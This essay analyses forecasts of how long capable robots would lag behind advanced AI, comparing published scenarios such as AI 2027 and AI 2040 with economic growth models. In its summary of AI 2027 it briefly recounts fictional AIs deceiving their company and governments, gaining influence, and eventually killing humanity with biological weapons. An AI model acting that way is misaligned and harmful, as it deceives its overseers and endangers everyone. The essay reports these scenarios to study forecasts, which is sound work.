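His AGI estimate has moved earlier. In January he said five to ten years, and at Stanford he said about 2030, plus or minus a year. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he already gave even odds for 2030 in January. If he still expects the robotics breakthrough when he did before, it would come roughly one to four years before AGI.

Amodei's expected date has become a little later. In Paris in 2025 he predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and a year later his range extended to early 2029. Anthropic sells software, so it gains less than Tesla from a short robotics lag, though predicting that AI will arrive soon helps it attract investors and customers. Anthropic's spending is more cautious than Amodei's forecasts. Fortune (2026) contrasts its plans with larger firms' commitments of hundreds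 of billions of dollars a year. Amodei told Patel that if he bought computing for the fastest case and revenue arrived one year late, Anthropic would go bankrupt. Patel replied that anyone who expected a country of geniuses within three years should still want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole was on course to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

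## The lag in published scenarios of rapid AI progress

A scenario is a detailed story of how the coming years might go. Writing one requires deciding who builds the robots, where, and who pays for them, so readers can see what makes the lag short or long, which they rarely can from a date given in an interview.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect of working against the company. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts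 it down and builds safer successors.

### Thirteen months in the race ending

In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. In AI research, each copy is twice as far ahead of the best human genius as that genius is ahead of a typical OpenBrain scientist, and it can quickly learn to beat top experts in other fields. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the US in Beijing. During 2028 both governments open special economic zones, where officials waive red tape and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. By the end of the year, 13 months after Agent-5 appeared, the zones are making a million new robots a month.

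Other starting points in the same story give other lags. The lag is 14 months from October 2027, when a newspaper reports that Agent-4 can automate most white-collar jobs. That report is the closest the story comes to a date for cognitive AGI. The lag is about six months from mid-2028, by which time Agent-5 is far beyond the best people in every field.

People do the first round of building in the zones, so work can start without capable robots. Agent-5 instructs a huge human workforce in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Office workers who have lost their jobs come for the very high pay. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories.

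Kokotajlo and colleagues give no date for the first capable robot, so their scenario has no separate capability lag. Kokotajlo explained why in a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He pictured Tesla's Optimus connected to a data centre, with superintelligent AI steering its arms as it welded one part after another. He argued that such AI would learn to operate robots extremely fast because, by definition, it needs no more data than a person does to learn. He expected production to be the tighter bottleneck. His argument doesn't show that existing robot hands are strong, sensitive or durable enough, which is where Rodney Brooks and Timothy Lee expect problems.

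A million robots a month is 12 million a year. The total in the slowdown ending includes humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly equipment, and if this figure does too, it is less extreme than it looks. The annual rate is similar to the output of humanoids and arms that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a surge in demand. The zones reach it about one year after Agent-5, so the scenario's extra speed depends on how much better superintelligent managers would be than the human ones Denain and Rivière assume.

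In the race ending, the AI also reaches a later milestone, self-sufficiency. By late 2029 robots and factories overcrowd the zones, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and goes on expanding into space, so it must be self-sufficient by then, at most 31 months after Agent-5 appeared. It could have been self-sufficient earlier, since it delays its attack out of caution.

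The authors chose 2027 because it was their most likely year for these events, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecast has a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the most likely year. Rodriguez's episode notes instead describe 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence when he published the scenario, and 2029 as his median by September 2025. Either way, the 13 months apply to a scenario in which AI arrives early, when robot makers have had little time to expand.

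### A few months in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Safer-3 beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task by February 2028. The US and China announce their special zones that same month, and AI 2027 projects production of a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The lag is four or five months from Safer-3, or two or three months from Safer-4, the superintelligence that arrives in April.

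Robots come sooner after superhuman AI in this ending mainly because the zones open sooner. In the race ending, Agent-5 spends its first months winning influence over the company and the government. Once the zones exist, production reaches a million robots a month within roughly half a year in both endings. The lag in *AI 2027* therefore depends more on when governments allow AI to build than on any difficulty in robotics.

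The slowdown ending describes the factories in more detail. Safer-3 designs new robots at superhuman speed and needs less real-world testing than human engineers would, because it has excellent simulations and because companies such as Tesla have already built large fleets of robots that supply training data. The assumption about existing fleets looks optimistic, since few humanoids were doing paid manual work in late 2026.

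American factories build about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of them might give 100,000 robots a month, or one per car. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The step from there to a million robots a month is harder to follow, because at one robot per car it would take every car factory in the country. Benjamin Todd's comparison by weight would allow about nine robots per car, or about 900,000 a month from the converted factories, but Denain and Rivière's comparison by floor space gives slightly less than one robot per car. Other factories could supply some of the million, since it also includes vehicles and assembly equipment.

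The authors accept that no country has ever converted its factories so quickly, but they think it is plausible because superintelligent AI could guide each worker by video call while also talking to every supplier and tracking every delivery. As a precedent, they cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the normal time. They say they are very sceptical of this claim and would otherwise have projected faster growth. Their caution is sensible, because Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres. Putting known equipment into a building is also easier than starting to manufacture a new machine whose parts nobody yet makes in volume.

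### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The authors estimate that the economy inside the zones would double in about a year if it had to supply everything itself. It grows faster at first because it can buy materials and machines from the much larger human economy, or strip old equipment for parts. This advantage shrinks as the zones outgrow what the human economy can provide.

In an appendix on robot economy doubling times, the authors base the estimate on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They assume that superintelligent managers could do something similar about five times as fast. At that speed, Denain and Rivière's three-year build-up, also based partly on wartime production, would take about seven months, which is close to the time the zones take in the scenario. The authors call the factor of five a reasonable guess and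 say they are very uncertain about it.

They then compare a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant covers 4.5 million square feet and makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. They estimate the plant's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons and would produce its own weight in cars in about five months. A skyscraper is probably heavier per square foot than a car plant, so the real time could be shorter. They conclude that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year.

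The comparison leaves out the steelworks, glassmakers and hundreds of parts suppliers that do much of the work before final assembly. Their buildings and machines would have to double too. If those suppliers' plants weighed four times as much as the assembly plant, the whole chain would need about two years to produce its own weight. A factory is also harder to make than the same weight of cars, because it contains precision machine tools.

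The scenario uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow. Plants and insects can double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and superintelligent designers wouldn't have to fit everything needed for reproduction into one organism. The scenario describes a robot economy that might eventually resemble an indigestible alga, spreading across the oceans and doubling twice a day. These examples show that physics allows very fast doubling, but they don't indicate how long it would take to design such a system.

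AI 2027 estimates that growth in its scenario speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold. For an economy that now doubles every 20 years, that means a doubling time of about eight months, which is still too slow for the end of the race scenario. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every eight months, the zones would build a little over 20 million robots in 2029. But by early 2030 in the scenario, the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean". This requires much faster growth in the last year, probably closer to the weeks-long doublings that the appendix treats as an eventual possibility.

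### Situational Awareness and the algorithms argument

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published ten months before *AI 2027*, argued that robots would delay the effects of AI by a few years at most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. In the essay's second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, hundreds of millions of AGIs take over AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which he expects to increase efficiency at least 100,000-fold. The resulting systems are vastly better than people, and he expects solving robotics to be one of the first things they do after automating all cognitive work.

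Aschenbrenner thinks robotics is mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, as *Situational Awareness Summarized* also notes, and that robot hardware is well on its way to being good enough. To get around the shortage of robot data, engineers have to start from models trained on text and images, then add simulation and trial and error. If people haven't managed this by the time AGI arrives, he expects the AGIs to do it, since they will be best at machine-learning research.

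AI would then take over the planning in factories and direct human workers, and swarms of robots would eventually replace those workers. He expects the delay to come from working out the remaining algorithms, from testing in the physical world, which is slower than testing in simulation, and from making the first robots before robots can build factories themselves.

General language models' gains in robot control in 2026 support part of this argument, but Brooks's doubts about robot hands count against the claim about hardware. The compressed decade applies to algorithms that researchers can test on computers, but durability tests on robot parts don't benefit in the same way. Aschenbrenner includes physical testing in his estimate of a few years but doesn't calculate how long it would take.

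### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a plan, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the project thinks it would otherwise have arrived. The project puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about it.

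In the plan, governments let AI advance to the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and stop there. These systems are cheaper and faster than people, and their numbers double once or twice a year. The economy is already growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading the right to use computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. Kokotajlo describes people living in new apartment buildings that large numbers of robots have built in the previous few years.

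The robots therefore arrive before superintelligence. Measured from 2040, the lag to widespread physical automation is minus three or four years. Measured from expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, it is around zero, or perhaps a year or two. Forethought expects the opposite order, with a rapid acceleration in AI research followed by a slower industrial explosion. The treaty changes the order by holding back software. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from the top-expert level to superintelligence in two months, which is too short to build many robots. The treaty extends that gap to several years, which is long enough.

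The negative lag is weak evidence of how hard robotics is, because the governments choose the date of superintelligence. It does depend on the important assumption that expert-level AI can design and run robots good enough to do nearly all paid manual work. If robots needed superintelligent designers, people would still have jobs in 2037, including building their own apartments. The treaty also limits robot production. According to an estimate in a footnote, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, and would grow more without the limits on AI and robots.

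One reader who wrote a favourable summary of the plan wished that the authors had explained their forecasts of robot automation more fully. Another asked what would happen if broadly capable robots came long after cognitive automation. One of the scenario's authors replied that the two are correlated, so anyone who thinks companies are close to automating AI research should expect them to be close to robots that can build power plants and chip factories. General models got better at robot control in 2026, which is evidence for that correlation. But two events can be closely correlated and still happen five years apart, so the reply doesn't establish how long the lag is.

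Military competition could also speed up the arrival of robots. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), the US and China sabotage each other's AI projects for about a year and then fight a war with drones and robots. China's industry, including its production of computing hardware, expands faster, so China wins and gets superintelligence sooner. In this branch, physical automation comes before superintelligence and helps to cause it. This order is plausible for a country that already makes most of the world's humanoids, but it requires AI that is not yet superintelligent to run a rapid industrial build-up.

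### Slower stories

*Android Dreams* (2025) was written by someone who had spent the previous year building AI for robots at Tesla's Optimus project and the robotics company Dyna. Its scenario covers 20 years and starts with single-purpose robots. In 2026 a fictional American firm called Waytek combines cheap Chinese hardware with recordings of people operating robots remotely, and trains its robots on one simple job, sorting packages. When they reach 80% of human performance, Waytek offers their labour to a sorting centre. Sceptics complain that the robots can't reason or handle anything new, but other firms copy the approach, and single-purpose robots dominate until 2030. Outside the scenario, the company Robotera already claims that its parcel-handling robots work at human speed.

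An announcement reposted in *Future of Robotics Predictions* predicts embodied general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle physical tasks in general, by 2031, and more robots than people by 2045. These dates are 14 years apart, but calculating the lag from cognitive AGI requires a separate date for cognitive AGI. If it came in 2027, the lag to embodied general intelligence would be up to four years, and if it came in 2030, up to one.

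Even this slower scenario requires very fast manufacturing growth. If the world had a million robots in 2031 and about nine billion in 2045, the fleet would have to double about 13 times in 14 years. Growth might continue for that long because robots could help build each other, and could help more as their share of manufacturing grew.

In *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, another online story, AI does AI research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, but the physical world changes more gradually. Robot factories on Mars are on course to cover the planet only in 2055. The author told readers that AI would still have to run expensive experiments, and that by then almost nothing would be limited by a lack of intelligence.

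One reader calculated that expanding from one square mile of factories to the whole surface of Mars would take about 25 doublings, or one a year from 2030. The reader found that rate reasonable for technology a little better than today's, but expected superintelligent AI to reach the doubling speed of grass within a year or two. This disagreement is about how far machines can improve, so it affects how fast the robot fleet grows much more than when the first capable robot arrives.

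### Objections to the robots and the building speed

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes most stories of rapid AI progress for having robots follow soon after powerful AI without specifying what engineers must solve. These stories mention a shortage of data and then assume that superintelligence will solve it. The criticism fits *AI 2027*, which has much more detail on factory conversion than on how a robot would handle a cable or a slippery part. It is weaker against Kokotajlo's argument that people can do the difficult jobs at first under AI direction. More broadly, the magazine argues that nobody knows how strongly robotics responds to better AI.

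Other readers objected to the design of the robots in *AI 2027*. One thought the scenario favoured humanoids too heavily. This reader argued that the world already has billions of human workers who follow instructions well, so a superintelligence might do better with small bodies on long arms, or four-legged machines with wheels for feet. A co-author agreed that the scenario should have emphasised humanoids less, but still expected them to matter because they can switch between many jobs, move themselves around and look after themselves. If a company could mass-produce only a few designs at first, he would choose humanoids and add specialised machines later. This is close to Lee's view that simple machines will eventually do most of the work, though Lee expects them to do so from the start.

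A different reader proposed a test for any design: robots can sustain themselves if 500 of them can make more than 500 replacements, along with the factory and machines they use, before wearing out. Changing 500 humanoids into 200 heavy crab-like robots and 200 delicate octopus-like ones might make the test easier to pass. Durability matters a lot in this test. Robots that last 10,000 hours must spend fewer than 10,000 hours of work on each new robot, including mining, parts and a share of the factory, and robots that last 500 hours must spend fewer than 500. *AI 2027* doesn't state how long its robots last.

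The strongest objection to the building speed came from a reader of *AI 2040* who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants. The reader wrote that many factory tasks that look simple need a specialist, and that even folding sheet metal is extremely difficult for machine learning. Even in an extremely aggressive case, the reader argued, it would take years for factories to build themselves because of permits, raw materials and transport. The reader expected a large industrial robotics company founded today to reach maturity around 2040.

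Governments can remove some of these delays by waiving permits in special economic zones, and superintelligent AI might supply the specialist knowledge. Materials and transport are harder to speed up. At five times the normal pace, converting an American car plant would take five to nine weeks instead of six to ten months, and one late supplier of gears, sensors or machine tools could hold up the whole line. The reader's examples, which included SpaceX and Uber, come from companies run by people, so they are weak evidence about factories run by superintelligent AI. They are better evidence against the *AI 2040* timetable, in which AI has no more than top human ability while the robots spread.

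The lags in the table are differences between dates in each story, except for Aschenbrenner's, which he states himself.

| Scenario | Start | Robot milestone | Lag | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Agent-5, November 2027 | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | 13 months | AI directs human builders in special zones |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Agent-5, November 2027 | AI no longer needs people, by mid-2030 | At most 31 months | Robot economy doubles in a year or less |
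| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Safer-3, February 2028 | A million robots a month, projected for mid-2028 | 4 to 5 months | AI converts car factories |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI, perhaps 2027 | Robots run factories | A few years at most | Robotics is mainly an algorithms problem |
| *AI 2040*, as described by Rodriguez and Cox | Superintelligence, 2040 | Robots build homes and 8% of Americans have jobs, 2036–37 | −4 to −3 years | A treaty delays superintelligence while automation spreads |
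| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, one branch | Superintelligence | War fought mainly with drones and robots | Negative | Faster industrial growth in China |
| *Android Dreams* | Embodied general intelligence, 2031 | More robots than people, 2045 | 14 years | Firms automate one task at a time before robots become general |
| *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* | AI does AI research, about 2028 | Robot factories cover Mars, 2055 | About 27 years | Experiments stay slow and intelligence stops being the limit |

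## Economic growth while physical work still needs people

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI directs human builders until there are enough robots to replace them. Growth models can estimate how much an economy could produce in such a period, when AI has multiplied cognitive work but physical work still depends on how many people do it. In these models, the robotics lag is this period.

### A hundredfold rise in cognitive work

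The simplest version has two inputs, cognitive work C and physical work P. Both are measured relative to today, and both have equal weight in output Y:

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P. Construction has a low elasticity, because adding many architects without adding bricklayers would not put up many more walls.

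Suppose that AI multiplies C by 100 while P stays the same, and that an hour of work earns what it adds to output.

| Elasticity | Output compared with today | Physical workers' share of income | Hourly pay for physical work compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 99% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 47 times | 2% | 1.5 times |

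At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between cognitive and physical work, even an infinite amount of cognitive work would only double output. This limit would hold for as long as the lag lasted, whether two years or twenty. At an elasticity of 1, output has no such limit and grows at half the rate of cognitive work throughout the lag. Once cognitive work and, with robots, physical work have both grown 100-fold, output reaches 100 times today's level at any elasticity, so a lag reduces output most when the elasticity is low.

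Displaced office workers could raise the ceiling on output by taking physical jobs. If they all did so and doubled P, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 3.9 times today's. Manual pay rises in every row of the table, and it would still rise after such an influx, though by less. But the formula leaves out unemployment and the time people need to change jobs, so manual wages could fall for a while first.

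### How well thinking can replace physical work

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* applies a model of this kind to the United States. The essay used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the O*NET database and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. It then assumes that remote work grows 100- to 1,000-fold and that half of the displaced remote workers move into other jobs. US GDP roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at 10. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to the essay, calculates a 300-fold gain if the elasticity is 10 and remote work grows a thousandfold. Over ten years, a doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise more than 25%.

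The author considers the high elasticity more likely, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. US GDP fell by only about 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though roughly a third of workers had suddenly moved to working from home. Fitting the model to American data gave an elasticity of 12.9, which the author advises readers to take with "a huge grain of salt".

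The pandemic is weak evidence about how well remote work can replace in-person work. It showed that accountants can do the same work from home, but not that more accounting can replace a bricklayer. Epoch AI accepts that many in-person tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along, but argues that the gain from automation would then still be very large, because AI could take over more of the economy. That holds only if the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is high. At an elasticity of 0.5, increasing the remote share from 34% to 60% raises the ceiling on output from about 1.5 to 2.5 times today's level, before any workers change jobs.

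The essay also uses estimates of how well skilled workers substitute for unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be near 4 after correcting for journals' preference for lower figures. But "skilled" in these studies mostly means having a degree, and many graduates, such as surgeons and dentists, work with their hands. No country in the studies saw its number of graduates per manual worker rise a thousandfold, so the estimates may not hold for a change of that size.

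The elasticity of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which are hard to substitute for each other because extra housing does little for a starving person. The essay treats it as a pessimistic floor. The economists Jones and Tonetti also use an elasticity below 1, between all the tasks in an economy, in a growth model calibrated to the history of automation. In their model, continuing automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Their automation is gradual, so these percentages don't describe the sudden arrival of cognitive AGI.

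An elasticity below 1 seems more realistic for making goods. Better design can save some steel and labour, but people still have to do the remaining mining, welding and installation. Substitution is easier in services, as when a video consultation replaces a visit to a clinic. An economy that could shift its spending towards software, entertainment and advice would therefore grow more during the lag than one where people wanted more houses and power stations.

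The same problem affects scientific research, which could otherwise shorten the lag. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7 in research and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, making technology advance ten times as fast takes about 3.7 times as much cognitive effort as it would if research were purely cognitive. That increase is small compared with the growth the paper projects for the AI workforce, which is at least ten-billion-fold in a decade.

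However, the footnote assumes an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited cognitive effort could raise total research effort only 3.3-fold, which is not enough to make progress ten times as fast. The paper gives other reasons for optimism. AI could choose experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation, and firms could reassign people to run experiments under AI management. These changes would help most in fields with good simulators, and robotics is only partly such a field.

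### An 80-year gap from two assumptions

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models growth without a separate physical sector. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with computing power, using a finite amount for each kind. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control the necessary machines, and he counts their energy use as part of the computing. In the model, AI eventually takes over all the work that long-run growth depends on. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, though people still earn the value of the computing power their work saves.

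A lag can still appear during the transition, because AI may become able to do different tasks at different times. If progress is limited by methods, AI takes over each task as soon as researchers find out how to automate it. Workers with skills that AI still lacks earn a large premium, which disappears all at once when AI can do the last of their tasks. Plumbers would then be highly paid during the lag, until their pay suddenly fell. If progress is limited by computing power, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least computing, and pay changes gradually. Restrepo gives no dates for either path.

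Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the missing division. He splits the economy into cognitive and physical work and makes physical work far more expensive to compute. His numerical example uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to replace an hour of cognitive work | 10^14 operations |
| Computing needed to replace an hour of physical work | 10^21 operations |
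| Computing available at the start | 10^22 operations a year |
| Growth of computing | About 22% a year (a continuous rate of 0.2) |
| Human labour | A billion hours a year, or about 500,000 full-time workers |
| Weight of each kind of work in output | 0.5, with an elasticity of 1 |

AI takes over a kind of work once there is enough computing to replace a billion hours of it. Cognitive work requires 10^23 operations a year, ten times the starting amount, which takes ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 years to reach. Physical work requires 10^30 operations a year, 100 million times the starting amount, which takes about 92 years. Labour receives all income at the start, about half between the two dates, and none after the second.

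The gap of about 80 years depends only on two numbers that Bara chose, the ratio between the two computing requirements and the growth rate of computing. It equals the logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate, or ln(10^7)/0.2, because the amount of labour and the starting stock of computing cancel out. Bara calls his parameters rough estimates, and the ratio of ten million is the highest that his sources allow. He cites 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for language models and 10^15 to 10^18 for robots doing dexterous work, so the ratio could be as low as 100.

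He also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If robot control improved at the rate Forethought estimates for AI algorithms, doubling every year, the gap would shrink a great deal.

| Computing needed for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Gap if only computing grows, at 22% a year | Gap if algorithms also double in efficiency every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 5 years |
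| 100,000 times | 58 years | 13 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 18 years |

The calendar dates are even less reliable than the gap. Bara first gives 10^22 as the world's AI computing capacity per second, then uses the same figure as the total for a year, which is too low by a factor of about 31.5 million. Correcting the starting stock alone would move both dates 86 years earlier, so the model would have AI taking over cognitive work decades ago and physical work in about six years. Bara writes that he normalised the units and that this doesn't affect the model's comparisons, which is true of the gap but not of the dates.

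Labour's half share is also an assumption, because at an elasticity of 1 each input's share of income always equals its weight, and Bara gave physical work a weight of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the hundredfold rise in cognitive work from the first example, physical workers would receive 99% of income.

Bara also considers tasks that AI can never do at any price. If the economy depends on even one of them, people keep a fixed share of income forever. He suggests that energy limits or the need for instant reactions might make a task impossible for AI, but he gives no example of such a task. Forethought points out that human-level physical skill must be possible, since human bodies have it, which makes it hard to defend the idea that no amount of money could automate a physical task.

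A more basic problem is that the model treats computing as the only requirement for automating physical work. It doesn't include robot bodies, gears or factories, so it leaves out most of the causes of delay that roboticists and manufacturers describe. Even the computing requirement is doubtful, since small neural networks like the one in Figure's Helix already control robot hands, though they can't yet do most manual tasks. The model shows that physical workers can keep a large share of income during a lag, but it doesn't independently estimate how long the lag will be.

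### How much AI direction could add

All these models hold physical work fixed, or let it grow only as people change jobs. By Forethought's estimate, AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold "within a few years", before robots take over the work. The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
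| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Firms far above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Displaced office workers take manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10 because it is unsure of every factor.

The estimated gain from better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Forethought extends this to three standard deviations, which only about one worker in 700 would reach if output follows a bell curve. An AI that told workers what to do next could probably remove much of the difference that comes from knowledge and planning, but it could not give an average worker the strength, steady hands or stamina of the best. Listening to instructions through an earpiece also takes time. But Forethought also allows for AI finding better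 methods than any worker uses today.

Differences between firms are harder to interpret. A highly productive firm may have newer machines, better products or less competition, and AI direction would not supply new machines. Forethought partly allows for this by using two standard deviations instead of three. Multiplying the two gains may also count some of the same advantage twice, since well-run firms probably attract and train better workers.

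No study supports the doubling of the manual workforce. If 34% of American work is remote, as Epoch AI found, moving all of it into physical jobs would increase physical labour by about 50%, and moving half of it would add about 25%. Some former office workers would be too old or unfit for heavy work, or unwilling to do it. Doubling is more believable for the machine-building economy that Binder analysed. Over half of the tasks there either need no body or would be unnecessary, so freeing the workers who do them could roughly double the number available for the rest.

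Gains of 1.5-fold from better workers, 1.7-fold from better organisations and 1.5-fold from new recruits would together multiply physical work by 3.8 instead of 10. That would still ease the bottleneck considerably. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in cognitive work doubles output if physical work stays fixed. Output rises about sevenfold if physical work also grows 3.8-fold, and about 18-fold if it grows tenfold.

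A larger problem is that workers need materials and equipment. Building ten times as many houses takes roughly ten times as much cement, timber and wiring, whoever directs the builders. Forethought multiplies people's productivity without estimating how quickly mines, kilns and power stations could expand. Binder estimates this for a world in which AI can already run robots, and expects overall production to take several years to double. In his estimate, electricity generation alone would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery. A tenfold rise in total physical output within a few years therefore looks too fast. A rise that large is more plausible in work that needs little extra equipment, such as repairs, than in heavy industry.

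### When people do only one task in twenty

The two-input model assumes machines can do either all physical work or none of it. In practice, machines would take over some physical tasks years before others, and the remaining tasks would hold back growth much less than the model suggests. Binder's figure of 20-fold growth when people still do one task in 20 comes from moving everyone into that task, which would then have 20 times as many workers.

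Output can still grow even if thinking can't replace physical work at all. If people still have to do a share s of today's work, and everyone moves into it, output can rise to 1/s times its present level.

| Work that people still have to do | Share of work | Highest output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| All non-remote tasks in the American economy (Epoch AI) | 66% | 1.5 times |
| All tasks needing dexterity in a machine-building economy (Binder) | 33% | 3 times |
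| One task in 20 | 5% | 20 times |
| Three tasks in 100 | 3% | 33 times |

The ceiling on output starts low and rises steeply as robots take over the last few tasks. Cutting the share of tasks that still need people from 66% to 33% doubles the ceiling, while cutting it from just 5% to 3% raises the ceiling by two thirds. The bottleneck is therefore tightest at the start of the lag, when AI has taken over office work and robots still do little. A robot that could do all but a tenth of manual tasks would remove most of the bottleneck.

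*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that if machines cut the labour needed per building to a tenth of today's, construction could grow tenfold without adding workers. Binder also expects workers from other industries to join in, with AI directing them through unfamiliar jobs. He thinks engineers will probably have found ways to automate the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. He calculates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, and at that rate 20-fold growth would take a little over four years.

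Binder's disagreement with more pessimistic models is partly about what to measure. Epoch AI's calculation is about GDP, which includes haircuts, teaching and restaurant meals. Binder measures physical output, and much of what he wants to expand is machinery and factories. He accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, which would slow GDP growth while the number of machines kept rising.

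The one-in-20 calculation also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. But the jobs that Binder finds hardest to automate, such as connecting cables by feel, take practice even with a good instructor. If only a quarter of the workforce could learn these jobs, the ceiling would fall from 20-fold to fivefold. Lee's point about distance also applies, because a worker at a mine in Chile can't spend the afternoon repairing a substation in Ohio.

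The ceiling also depends on the share of working hours that still need people, which Binder's percentages don't measure. An activity that makes up 5% of his list could take 10% of working time, which would halve the ceiling. A new factory might also need more human work than an old one, because installing equipment is among the hardest jobs to automate and a fast-growing economy does a lot of it. Binder's factory-assembled equipment would reduce this work at new sites, but people would still have to keep existing power stations and refineries running while new ones were built.

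## Economic growth once robots build robots

The ceiling on output disappears once machines can do every task needed to make more machines, because the economy can then build its own workers. This happens late in the robotics lag, near the point of self-sufficiency and possibly years after the first capable robot.

Suppose that each dollar of machinery produces q dollars of goods a year, that firms reinvest a share s of those goods, and that a share w of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery then grows at the rate

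g = s × q − w

With a fixed workforce, q falls as machinery piles up, because nobody is available to run the extra machines. Growth slows until somebody invents better methods. Binder notes that economists usually expect rich countries to need new ideas to keep growing, and that this assumes nobody can manufacture workers. If the machinery includes robots, an economy can add machines and workers together, so q stays the same and growth continues until materials or demand run out.

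Reinvestment can also rise once robots can staff new factories. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment because there would be no one to staff additional factories. The end of the lag therefore changes the growth rate as well as the level of output. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour might multiply physical output tenfold once, whereas an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold every 3.3 years.

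### Forethought's two estimates

The simplest way to estimate how fast machinery could copy itself is to divide its value by the value of what it makes in a year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of equipment a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. By this method, Forethought gets about two years for American manufacturing, which by its figures produced $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital.

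The figures for manufacturing's output and fixed assets should both be in trillions of dollars, not billions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024) puts manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.68 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of official data on fixed assets, shows that hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets that year, so all of manufacturing can't have held only $5.4 billion. The mistake doesn't change the result, because the method divides one number by the other and both are a thousand times too small. Forethought's summary of the method also inverts the division, but its worked calculation has the numbers in the right order.

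New machines can start making more machines before the two years are over, and this compounding would cut the doubling time to 1.4 years (ln 2 × 5.4/2.6). If a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

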